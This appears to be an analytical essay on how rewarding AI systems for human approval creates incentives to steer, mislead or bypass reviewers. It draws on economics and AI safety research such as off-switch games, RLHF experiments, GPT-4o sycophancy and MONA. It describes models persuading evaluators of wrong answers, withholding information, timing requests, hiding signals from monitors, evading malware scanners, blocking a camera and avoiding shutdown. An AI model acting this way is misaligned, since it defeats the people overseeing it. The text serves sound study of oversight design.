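Patriot's software, drug warnings and hospital monitors were not rewarded for how people responded to them, and people still missed much of what mattered. Rewarding a system for each approval adds pressure to get a yes. The system can get more approvals by making better proposals, as its developers hope, or by steering the reviewer, which means shaping what the reviewer sees, when, or how often. Some rewards also favor bypassing the reviewer, but a system that steers well has less need to do so.

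Economists and political scientists worked out much of the theory of steering long before AI agents existed, by studying employees, prosecutors and school boards, who all need somebody else's approval.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its model, a manager and an employee face several projects that look identical until someone investigates. Some are so bad that nobody would pick a project blindly. The manager has probability E of learning what every project is worth, and the employee has probability e. Both can raise their chances by working harder. The manager has formal authority throughout.

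If the manager knows the facts, she picks her favorite project, whatever the employee proposes. If only the employee knows them, he proposes his own favorite and she approves it. If neither knows, nothing goes ahead. The employee therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E)e, where E is the chance that the manager knows the facts and e is the chance that the employee does. If E is 30% and e is 90%, the manager decides 30% of the time, the employee decides 63% of the time, and nothing goes ahead the other 7% of the time. If extra duties cut E to 10%, the employee's share rises to 81%, although the manager has the same right to refuse as before.

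She isn't being careless when she approves. Let B be the value of her favorite project, and let α be the fraction of that value she can expect from the employee's favorite. She gets B if she knows the facts herself and αeB on average if she relies on the employee, so her own knowledge is worth (1 − αe)B. If B is 100 hours of saved work and e is 90%, her knowledge is worth 64 hours when α is 0.4 but only 19 hours when α is 0.9. She therefore has less reason to check an employee who is competent and shares her aims. Likewise, a sensible reviewer checks a good system less than a poor one, and so is less likely to catch the bad proposals it still makes.

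This argument assumes that approving blindly is better than doing nothing, which may not be true. If 99 proposals in 100 each save an hour and the other one destroys 200 hours of work, the average approval loses about an hour. A reviewer who couldn't check that system's proposals should refuse them all. Approving unread proposals is reasonable only if the bad ones are rare and mild enough.

Aghion and Tirole list several conditions that give the employee more real authority while the manager keeps the formal kind:

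- **Overload.** A manager with many subordinates learns less about each one's projects.
- **Urgency.** If delay costs money, the manager investigates only briefly, and if she trusts the employee enough she doesn't investigate at all.
- **A reputation for leniency.** A manager may choose to overrule only on important matters, so that employees keep bringing her ideas.
- **Better performance measurement.** An employee paid for results works harder to find projects, and the manager has less reason to check him.
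- **Several owners.** Each gets only part of the benefit of checking, so each may leave it to the others.

They see some benefit in the manager's loss of control. An employee who expects his boss to overrule him has less reason to look for good projects, and in their model a firm does best when its managers are somewhat overloaded. Orzach and Quist (2024), in *Managerial Intervention, Employee Motivation, and Collaboration*, show that intervention can instead motivate employees when the two sides' aims are close and the manager's information is valuable. They give the example of Apple's designers, who found Steve Jobs's constant interventions motivating even though he once asked for 50 versions of a cardboard box. Both arguments are about human motivation. Refusals don't discourage software, so a reviewer who loses control through inattention probably gains less in return than a manager would.

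In the model, the employee can also gain by withholding information. Suppose he knows something that would make the manager's investigation easier. If she learns the facts, she picks her own favorite project, which gives him a fraction β of what his favorite would have given him. If she doesn't, he gets his favorite with probability e. He therefore gains from helping her only if β is greater than e. An employee who finds his preferred project nine times in ten does better to keep quiet unless her choice would give him more than 90% of what his own would. For a very capable system, e is close to one, so even a small difference in aims would leave the system better off with an uninformed reviewer.

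Timing can work the same way. Aghion and Tirole suggest, without modeling it fully, that an employee with a project the manager wouldn't like might submit it late, when she has less time to review it. But the manager might learn to be suspicious of late proposals.

### Persuasion without lying

The employee's advantage comes from knowing more than the manager. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that someone can gain by choosing what evidence to produce, even without hiding or falsifying any of it.

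In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction in every case, and a judge wants to convict only the guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides what to investigate, which tests to order and which questions to ask, and must by law report the full result. The judge knows all this and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

The example works the same way at an approval gate. Suppose 300 of 1,000 proposals are good, the reviewer approves anything at least 50% likely to be good, and the system chooses which checks to run and reports the results honestly. If the checks revealed exactly which proposals were good, the reviewer would approve 300. The system can get more approvals by choosing a check that passes all 300 good proposals and 300 of the 700 bad ones. A proposal that passes then has a 50% chance of being good, so the reviewer approves all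 600.

| What the reviewer sees | Good proposals approved | Bad proposals approved | Proposals refused | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 700 |
| All the facts | 300 | 0 | 700 | 1,000 |
| The check that wins most approvals | 300 | 300 | 400 | 700 |

The system has doubled its approvals, and half of them are bad. The reviewer's beliefs are still correct on average, since they give 600 proposals a 50% chance of being good and 400 no chance, which averages to the true figure of 30%. But they gain nothing from the evidence, because they make 700 correct decisions, the same number as if they had refused every proposal without reading it.

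One way to measure real authority is to count how often a superior overrules subordinates, but Aghion and Tirole note that anyone who does this must correct for the proposals that subordinates hold back because they expect to lose. In the persuasion example, the count misleads even though nobody holds anything back. The reviewer has a veto rate of 40% and a catch rate of 57%, and every refusal is correct, which would probably impress an auditor.

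The highest approval rate the system can achieve is the share of good proposals divided by the confidence the reviewer requires. If 30% of proposals are good and the reviewer requires 50% confidence, that is 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 60%. If the reviewer required 90%, the maximum would be about 33%. Out of 1,000 proposals, about 333 would then be approved, and about 33 of those would be bad. A reviewer who would otherwise accept 50% confidence but could commit to requiring 90% would make about 967 correct decisions instead of 700, provided that the system adapted its checks to the stricter standard.

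The calculation changes when most proposals are good, as they are for coding agents. A reviewer who requires 50% confidence and knows that 97% of proposals are good will approve them all without any evidence. Evidence could only reduce the number of approvals, so the system's best policy is to provide nothing informative. It has a reason to show more only if the reviewer requires more than 97% confidence, perhaps because a bad action would be disastrous.

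A real reviewer with an independent source of evidence can do better than the one in this example. But Kamenica and Gentzkow assume the reviewer knows how the evidence was chosen and allows for it correctly. Someone who learned to trust a check when it was strict may go on trusting it after it has become lax, and could then approve far more than 60%.

The example also assumes that both sides know how many defendants are guilty. In *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025), the prosecutor knows only that the court convicts 40% of them. That is closer to the position of a system trained on records of approvals, and such records are weak evidence of quality. If the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence, then at least half of the convicted defendants are guilty, and at most half of the acquitted ones are. With a 40% conviction rate, anywhere from 20% to 70% of all defendants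 could therefore be guilty.

### When refusal is the worse option

In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978), voters can only accept a proposal someone else wrote or live with what happens if they refuse. Better information wouldn't help them, because they already know everything relevant.

In the model, an official such as a school superintendent wants the largest possible budget and puts a single figure to a referendum. If the voters reject it, spending goes to a fallback level set by law. Suppose the typical voter would like to spend $10 million and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If the fallback is $8 million, this voter will accept anything up to $12 million. If the fallback is zero, which would close the schools, the voter will accept up to $20 million. The worse the fallback, the more the official can get.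 If the fallback is $10 million or more, the official can't get any increase.

Romer and Rosenthal conclude that voters may be better off if the official can raise some tax without asking them, because this removes the threat of closed schools. They call this conclusion seemingly perverse. A veto over everything can leave people with less control than a veto over increases alone.

Oregon later provided a test. Before 1987, its school districts often faced a fallback at or near zero. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" kept the fallback at or above the previous year's spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that the safety net sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

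Suppose an AI agent is moving a company's customer records to a new database and asks permission for the next step when the old database is already offline. The step is risky, but refusing it would leave the company without working records. A reviewer who fully understood the risk might still approve, even though they would have refused the whole plan an hour earlier. Aghion and Tirole describe a similar effect when a manager can stop a project only after it has started. Because stopping is costly, she lets the project continue unless she would have much preferred another.

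In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the law sets the fallback and the official can't change it, but an agent that chooses when to ask can partly set the fallback itself. If its reward depends on approvals or finished tasks, training could favor asking late, when refusal would do the most harm. This extrapolates from the theory, and no experiment described here has tested it. A reviewer who can easily ask for a different proposal, however, as Claude Code's users can when they reject a plan, is better off than the Oregon voters.

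### Steering needs no intent

The prosecutor and the superintendent know they are steering their reviewers, but a system can end up doing this without any representation of the reviewer. Selecting for behavior that wins approval is enough to produce the steering.

Suppose a system can describe the same actions in two styles. Reviewers approve 90% of requests that list every side effect and 97% of those that give a short, confident summary. The system starts by using each style half of the time, and after each round of training it uses each style in proportion to the approvals that style received. After ten rounds, about 68% of requests are confident summaries, and after 30 rounds about 90% are. This happens without anyone choosing to hide the side effects or planning to mislead reviewers.

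The same training process could arrive at something like the prosecutor's strategy without calculating it. Checks that let more bad proposals through win more approvals, until reviewers stop trusting the checks. Training would therefore push the checks to become more lenient as they approach that point.

Rewarding a system for winning approval can also improve it. If reviewers can tell good proposals from bad ones, better proposals win more approvals, as the designers intended. Problems arise when it is easier to make a proposal look right than to make it right, and the reviewer can't tell the difference. How often ordinary training leads to this has to be settled by experiment, and the best-known experiment is disputed.

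### Evaluators who approved more wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to tune language models. People rate a model's answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict those ratings. Training then pushes the first model toward answers for which the reward model predicts high ratings.

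One task was to answer questions about long stories by picking one of two answers and arguing for it. The researchers tried two reward models for this, one built from judgments of similar arguments and one from the general preferences of chatbot users. The other task was to write short programs. A pilot study had found that people judged programs mostly by running a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

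The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers to judge the answers and 10 students who knew the programming language to judge the programs. The readers had three minutes per answer and the students had ten minutes per program. Both groups earned more for correct judgments, and neither knew whether the output came from before or after training.

| Task | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Share of wrong outputs approved, before and after training |
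|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the models were right. On programming, evaluators caught about 70% of wrong programs before training and 52% after. With the task-specific reward, they did worse than chance on the questions.

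The evaluators were still trying after the models were trained. They used the full three minutes on the questions, as they had before, and took slightly longer on the programs. But the trained models' invented evidence was more convincing and their arguments were more consistent. Their programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on tests they wrote themselves, which the programs tended to pass. One trained model's program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but its error was easier to find.

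When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people much less. This suggests that the imperfect reward caused the damage, not training itself.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, dispute that this was ordinary training. They inspected the code and found that it cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions couldn't be answered from what remained. The reward models weren't given the stories, so they couldn't identify right answers. The system usually couldn't work out the right answer either, so training could reward little except persuasive argument.

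They reran the question task with the general reward, a newer model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original setup. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so some of the original result may have depended on the older model. In the programming task, they found that the code had cut off about 35% of the problem descriptions. It had also limited the length of the programs, which might itself have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They did not retrain the programming model.

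Wen's team replied that shortened texts and poorly informed judges are realistic. Chandna and colleagues answered that the original paper never mentioned these features and that a developer would normally treat them as bugs. They seem right about that, and the 2024 figures are poor evidence of what well-run training does by default. But Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and nobody has shown whether the remaining 28% of wrong answers in their corrected version became more convincing during training.

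The flawed setup is still informative about approval gates. A reward model that is given an argument but not the story is much like a reviewer who sees only the system's own account of what it is about to do. Training for approval made the arguments more persuasive without improving the work. Both original models were small and are now old. A stronger model would get more answers right, but it might also write more convincing arguments for its wrong ones.

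### The GPT-4o update

The clearest case from a deployed product involves approval of answers rather than actions. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and users complained that it had started flattering them. OpenAI said the model was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions," in a description that lennxa reproduces in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. OpenAI withdrew the update.

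OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer account, OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it believed the changes together had weakened the influence of the primary reward signal.

OpenAI's checks before the launch also relied partly on user approval. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some expert testers found the model slightly "off," but that good results from a trial with users persuaded OpenAI to go ahead. The trial measured, among other things, how often users gave a thumbs-up. A model trained to win thumbs-up could be expected to do well on that measure whether or not it had improved. OpenAI could veto the launch, but some of the evidence it had for that decision was the kind of approval the model had been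 trained to win.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and the company said each change may have contributed. So the ratings were probably part of the cause, but OpenAI's account doesn't establish how large a part.

### A loop from tired approvals to training

Steering could get worse over time if developers train agents on approvals from inattentive reviewers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how this might happen. People who supervise agents for long periods lose attention and skill, and approve more without checking. Developers treat the approvals as signs of success and train on them. The next version of the agent produces more confident summaries and simpler plans that are easy to skim, so people check even less.

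The authors call this loop "potential." The evidence is fairly good for one part of it, that people approve things without checking them, and weaker for another, that they check less as they tire. The weaker evidence includes the late-session decline among Anthropic's testers. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests.

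It is much less clear whether such approvals are used in training. Companies do train chatbots on human ratings, as the GPT-4o case shows. Mitchell and colleagues point out that companies often evaluate agents by completed tasks and by how often users disapprove. These evaluations can influence which version a company releases, but they don't train the agent on clicks at a permission prompt. If a company did train on clicks like those of Anthropic's testers, it would reward the agent for about six in every seven dangerous commands.

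Wen's experiment and the GPT-4o update both suggest, with the caveats already given, that rewarding approval can change what a system produces. Some evidence also suggests that the changed output makes people less wary. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took fluent writing or the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy, and preferred and trusted models that flattered them. But Wen's evaluators approved more wrong answers while working as hard as before, so the loop could run even with reviewers who never tire, as long as the system's mistakes become harder to see.

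Nobody has yet observed the whole cycle, in which careless approvals from one group of reviewers train an agent that makes the next group more careless. Showing it would require records of what reviewers checked, which approvals went into training, and how the agent's requests changed from one version to the next. Only developers are likely to have all three.

Mitchell and colleagues propose several ways to interrupt the loop, and stress that it can arise even if no developer wants tired users. It only takes a reward that treats a yes from someone who read the request the same as a yes from someone who didn't.

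## Which rewards give a system no reason to get around the veto?

Suppose a system earns 10 points for finishing a task, whether or not the reviewer approved it. If the system waits for approval and the reviewer grants it with probability q, it earns 10q points on average. If it bypasses the reviewer, it earns 10 minus the expected penalty. Waiting is at least as good only if the expected penalty is 10(1 − q) or more, which is the average loss from waiting for approval.

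| Chance of approval | Average points from waiting | Smallest expected penalty that removes the gain from bypassing | Fine needed if one bypass in 20 comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 9.7 | 0.3 | 6 |
| 80% | 8 | 2 | 40 |
| 10% | 1 | 9 | 180 |

A stricter reviewer therefore gives the system more reason to bypass the veto. If an office replaces a reviewer who approves 97% of proposals with one who approves 80%, the expected penalty for bypassing has to rise from 0.3 to 2 to remove that reason.

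A penalty based on the average approval rate can also be too small. A system that can predict the reviewer's answers will recognize that some proposals have only a 10% chance of approval. A penalty of 0.3 would deter it from bypassing the reviewer on a typical proposal, but the system would still earn more reward by bypassing on proposals the reviewer would probably refuse, which are the ones the veto is meant to stop.

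Penalties work only when someone detects the bypass, and training can make detection harder. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that loses points whenever a scanner finds malicious code in what it sends out. Training might teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. The paper compares such penalties to a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

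A designer can also reduce how much reward the system loses when the reviewer refuses its proposal. If the system can then propose a safer method worth 8 points, and the reviewer is sure to accept it, the system loses only 2 points instead of 10. With a reviewer who approves 80% of first proposals, the necessary penalty falls from 2 points to 0.4.

The designer could go further and give the full 10 points for a refusal as well. Stuart Armstrong proposed compensation of this kind for agents that people interrupt. The system then loses nothing by waiting, but it also gains nothing by proposing something the reviewer will accept. The reward for a refusal also has to be exact, because at 11 points the system would do better by getting itself refused.

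Researchers disagree about whether it is always a fault for a system to seek a stop. In defining the shutdown problem, the philosopher Elliott Thornley calls for agents that neither prevent nor cause the pressing of a shutdown button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the requirement not to cause it, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps should encourage people to shut it down. That is a good reason to tolerate some requests for a stop, but it doesn't apply to a system that seeks vetoes because they earn it extra reward.

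Of these rewards, only full compensation removes the incentive to steer the human toward approval, because the system then gains nothing from a yes. Under the others, a system that raises its chance of approval from 80% to 97% by describing the task more favorably gains 1.7 points on average without bypassing anyone. Awarding points for approvals instead of finished tasks gives the system no reason to skip the approval step, since skipping it earns nothing, but the system still has a strong incentive to steer.

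In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that good intentions don't remove the incentive to get around a veto. If a system treats its goal as settled and sees no value in correction, any chance of an override lowers how much of the goal it can expect to achieve. A goal of human welfare would rule out killing the people who hold the veto but might still allow managing them, because a goal that adds up everyone's welfare gives little weight to a small loss for a few overseers. Clark concedes that the argument shows the direction of the incentive but not its size, so it doesn't predict what any particular system will do. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) cites evidence that some leading language models have occasionally acted to avoid shutdown in simple tests.

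Clark wants a veto that is "cheap to pay and expensive to evade." In the arithmetic above, that means the system loses little from each refusal and faces a large expected penalty for bypassing the veto. Clark also notes, as an exception to the argument, that a system unsure of its goal may have an incentive to keep the veto.

### A system that is unsure what people want

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, work out when that exception holds. Their system aims to benefit a human but doesn't know exactly what the human wants. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow or block it.

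Suppose an action has an 80% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A perfect reviewer would allow the action only when it was good, so deferring to the reviewer is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. The system gains 4 points by deferring instead of acting at once, because the reviewer knows whether the action is good and the system does not.

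Real reviewers make mistakes. If the reviewer misjudges good and bad actions at the same rate r, deferring is worth 0.8 × 10 × (1 − r) − 0.2 × 20 × r, or 8 − 12r. This is better than acting at once only if r is below one third.

Deferring to a reviewer who approves everything is worth 4, the same as acting, so even a slight delay would make bypassing the reviewer worth more. If the reviewer refuses 3% of requests at random, deferring is worth 0.97 × 4 = 3.88, slightly less than acting without review. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a refusal that doesn't depend on the action's value to a lightning strike, which stops the system without giving it any information.

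The system also has to be unsure of the action's value. If it is certain that the action is worth +10, deferring is worth 10q, as it was for the system that earned points for finishing tasks, and any chance of a mistaken refusal makes bypassing the veto better. If it is 99% sure, with the same stakes, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1r, so it should defer only to a reviewer who errs less than about 2% of the time.

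It can be reasonable for a system to act without allowing a veto. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But the system decides whether to defer using its own estimate of its reliability, which may be wrong. Suppose a good action is worth 10, a bad one −20 and a vetoed one 0, and the reviewer errs 5% of the time. A system that is 99% sure its action is good, when it should be 80% sure, will act alone and achieve 4 on average, when deferring would have achieved 7.4.

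A designer who tries to fix this by making the system as uncertain as possible will end up with a less useful system. In the paper's simulations, the system produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. More uncertainty than that strengthened the incentive to defer but reduced the system's value, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from. For example, a system that has no idea which of 50 plans a person would like can't pick a good one to propose.

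### What the reviewer has to contribute

The original analysis assumed that the system's beliefs follow a bell curve and that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, removed both assumptions and showed that five numbers determine the system's choice: the chance that the action is good, its average value if good, its average value if bad, and how often the reviewer decides correctly in each case.

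When acting is better than switching off, the system does better by deferring if the expected harm the reviewer prevents is greater than the expected benefit the reviewer blocks. In the example, bad outcomes subtract 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average and good ones add 0.8 × 10 = 8. The reviewer therefore has to refuse bad proposals at more than twice the rate of good ones.

Reviewers A and B both had a 3% veto rate, but a helpful system would have much more reason to bypass B. A refused 18 bad proposals and 12 good ones, so consulting A is worthwhile if the harm from a bad proposal is more than two thirds of the benefit from a good one. B refused three bad proposals and 27 good ones, so consulting B is worthwhile only if the harm is more than nine times the benefit.

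For a rough comparison with coding agents, suppose a reviewer approves 97% of good proposals, like Claude Code's users with ordinary prompts, and catches 13.6% of bad ones, like Anthropic's testers. Those percentages come from different groups of people, and the payoffs of +10 and −20 are invented. With these numbers, deferring is worth about 4.3 points and acting alone is worth 4, so the reviewer still helps a little. But if the delay from asking took away half a point, a system whose only goal was to help would do better not to ask.

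When a reviewer stops more bad proposals, a system rewarded for finished tasks therefore gains more by bypassing the reviewer, while a system that aims at the human's benefit has more reason to defer. The off-switch result depends on the system aiming at the human's benefit, a goal that developers can't specify directly. They usually have to reward something they can measure, such as finished tasks or approvals, and a system trained that way may be uncertain about what people want and still not aim to provide it.

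Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge two other limits. Their game has a single decision, whereas an agent at work makes many. In the game, the system can learn what the human wants only from the human's answer. If it could learn this another way, it might have reason to disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself.

### When each side knows something different

The original off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that without this assumption, a system may do better by sometimes avoiding the off switch, even when the human is perfectly rational and both have the same goal.

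In their example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the person knows which. Another AI agent supplies code that works properly on only one of the versions, and only the assistant knows which one. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these values, and not running it is worth zero:

| | Code written for 1.0 | Code written for 2.0 |
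|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person does best to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code loses 1 on average, and approve on version 2.0, where it gains 2. Always asking is therefore worth 1.

The person and the assistant can do better if the assistant runs the 1.0 code without asking and asks only about the 2.0 code. Running the 1.0 code is worth 1 on average. Asking less often helps because the person can infer from a request that the code is for version 2.0. The person can then approve it only on a matching computer, which is worth 2.5 on average. The overall average is 1.75.

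A fuller request, in which the assistant could say which version the code was for, would help more. The person would then approve only the two matching combinations, and always asking would be worth 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant that can pass on everything it has observed loses nothing by always deferring. Many approval prompts in coding agents fall short of this because they show a command without its effects.

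Giving the person more information, but not all of it, can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three operating system versions, the assistant always asks when the person can see only the first digit of the version number. When the person can see the whole number, the best plan has the assistant run one type of code without asking. The expected value rises from 1 to 4/3 even though the assistant defers less. Letting the assistant send one more kind of message can also reduce how often it asks.

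Less deference is good for the person in these examples because the assistant has the same goals as the person. But a company couldn't tell from how often its agent asks whether the agent is staying silent to help or to get around a veto for its own ends. It would need to know the agent's goals, which are usually what it is trying to find out.

Garber and colleagues also consider a person who infers nothing from being asked. Giving that person more information can make the outcome worse, so even a helpful assistant might have reason to withhold some of it. Withholding information is a form of steering, and a reviewer who has stopped asking why a request appeared may be more exposed to it.

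These results assume that the system loses nothing by asking. Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave showed in 2022 that the original game's main results also need this assumption. In the example with +10 and −20, a system would still ask a perfect reviewer as long as the delay reduced its reward by less than 4 points. But if the reviewer erred 30% of the time, deferring would be worth only 4.4 points, and losing half a point to the delay would be enough to make the system act alone.

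### Sharing the cost of asking

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) builds that penalty into the reward. At each step, the system either acts or asks, and the human either trusts it or oversees it. The human can intervene only if the system asks and the human is overseeing. If the system acts without asking, nobody can stop it, so safety depends on its incentive to ask.

They prove that, under two conditions, if the system gains by switching from asking to acting at some point, the switch can't leave the human worse off. The first is that the interaction is a potential game, in which a single shared score tracks what each side gains by changing its own behavior. The second, which they call the ask-burden assumption, is that the part of the human's payoff outside that score doesn't fall when the system asks less. This assumption might fail if a reviewer needed regular requests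 to stay in practice.

The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the system and the human the same reward. Overman and Bayati subtract a large penalty for any unsafe action and small penalties for asking and overseeing. They point out that the guarantee is then almost automatic, because anything that raises one side's reward raises the other's by the same amount. The hard part is writing the reward, since someone has to specify which actions are unsafe in every situation.

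One test deducted 50 points for an unsafe action and 0.1 points each for asking and overseeing. If oversight always prevents the unsafe action and correcting it brings no further deduction, asking and overseeing together raise the expected score, despite their 0.2-point deduction, whenever the chance of an unsafe action is above 0.4%. Unlike a penalty for bypassing the veto, the 50-point deduction is for the harm itself, so it applies whether or not the system asked first.

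The guarantee weakens quickly when the two sides' interests differ. Overman and Bayati show that if each side's reward differs from the shared reward by up to 0.1 points per step, and each step counts for 1% less than the one before, a change that benefits the system could lower the human's reward by up to 40 points. This worst-case loss is close to the 50-point penalty for an unsafe action.

They also trained two copies of a language model, one as the system and one as the human, on tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. The system learned to ask at 99.4% of risky steps and only 3.9% of safe ones, and the simulated human learned to oversee at 99.8% of risky steps. This shows that training can produce selective requests when the reward identifies the harm correctly. It doesn't show that people would oversee as reliably, because the simulated human had no other work and didn't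 tire.

### Training as if nobody will interrupt again

An agent that learns from experience may learn to avoid the veto even if nobody expected the reward to encourage this. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half of the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. The average reward for carrying falls to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner wanted it to carry boxes.

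Their remedy is to make the robot learn as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. Some standard methods already do this. Q-learning estimates the long-term value of an action by assuming the agent will make the best available move next, whatever it actually does. Sarsa, a related method, instead uses the move the agent actually makes, even if a person forces that move.

Suppose an action leads to a place where the best next move is worth 10, but a person stops the agent there half the time, which leaves it with nothing. Leaving aside any discount for delay, Q-learning values the action at 10, while Sarsa values it at about 5. If another route is worth 7, the Sarsa agent will take it and so avoid the place where people interrupt. Orseau and Armstrong fix this with a small change to Sarsa, so that after an interruption it updates its estimate with a move the agent itself would have chosen.

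The proof requires that the stop button sometimes fail during learning, because an agent that people always stop in the same situation may never learn what happens after it. One schedule that meets the proof's conditions lets a stop fail with probability 1/√n after n visits to a situation, which is 10% after 100 visits and 1% after 10,000. A person could press the button again at the next step, but even one missed stop may be too many if the machine is dangerous.

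Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the designer has written the correct reward for the task. Their method stops interruptions from distorting a good reward but can't fix a bad one. They left open whether it extends to policy-search methods, which adjust behavior directly instead of estimating the value of each action. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) lists one such method, policy gradient, as not safely interruptible, though a simple modification sometimes helps. Developers often use policy-gradient methods to train language models, so the result for Q-learning doesn't automatically carry over to today's agents.

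Safe interruptibility also treats a stop differently than the Off-Switch Game does. The warehouse robot should learn nothing from a shutdown in the rain, because the rain doesn't mean carrying boxes was a bad idea. At an approval gate, a refusal often means the proposal was bad, and a system that ignored it would keep making similar proposals. A designer might therefore want the system to ignore stops for maintenance or weather but learn from refusals based on the proposal itself, which requires someone to record the reason for each stop.

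### Judging each step before its results are known

Farquhar and colleagues' method, MONA, targets plans that take several steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits a step with the rewards that come later. In the earlier customer records example, taking the old database offline before asking might raise the chance of approval from 80% to 97%. If approval is worth 10 points, ordinary training credits that step with an extra 1.7 points, even if nobody would have endorsed the step.

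MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") gives each step its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgment of how useful the step will be, made without seeing what follows. Taking the database offline would earn credit only if the overseer thought it was a good idea at the time. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only as far as the overseer can see why each step is useful.

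In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests. Its measured score was therefore high, but its code did badly on better tests the researchers kept back. With MONA, the measured score was lower but the code was better, although both versions received the same feedback at each step.

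In another experiment, a model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide from the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model with ordinary training learned to signal nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The model trained with MONA didn't do this, and it scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

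The third setting was a simple grid in which an agent could block a camera and then collect a reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, using the original project's released data, that the agent did this in 91.5% of cases after ordinary training and never after MONA. These settings are small and artificial, but they show MONA working on the kind of plan it was designed to prevent.

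An agent trained with MONA can still gain from gaming a single step by making its current request look better than it is, and Farquhar and colleagues say that the incentive to influence the person giving approval remains. For an approval gate, MONA would remove the reward for arranging events beforehand so that a later request succeeds, but not the reward for a misleading summary in the request. It also changes only what training encourages, so a model might still behave in ways it learned elsewhere.

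The overseer's judgment must not depend on results. In a variation of the loan experiment, the researchers gave each rewritten application to a fixed copy of the model and judged the application by how well that copy's decision turned out, and the hidden signals came back. A company would be making the same mistake if it scored an agent's early steps by whether reviewers later approved the agent's requests.

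The drawback of MONA is that the agent won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't recognize. Farquhar and colleagues mention Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to experts and turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably not have found it. In January 2025, they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because the possible harm was still limited and developers could rely on monitoring. That advice is weaker for agents that now run long tasks with access to real systems, because they can do more damage.

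Heath replaced the ideal overseer with a trained model, which is closer to what a company would have. The agent still never blocked the camera, but in the best run it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the ideal overseer. Heath's runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, against about a million in the original, so the agent may not have learned enough. The pilot doesn't show whether longer training would restore performance on the task, bring back the cheating, or both.

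MONA also requires steps small enough for the overseer to judge, which means more judgments. At an approval gate, these would add to the many requests that already tire reviewers. But MONA's overseer works during training, when no task is waiting, and can spend hours on a step or consult a team of specialists, which a reviewer with 48 seconds for each proposal can't do.

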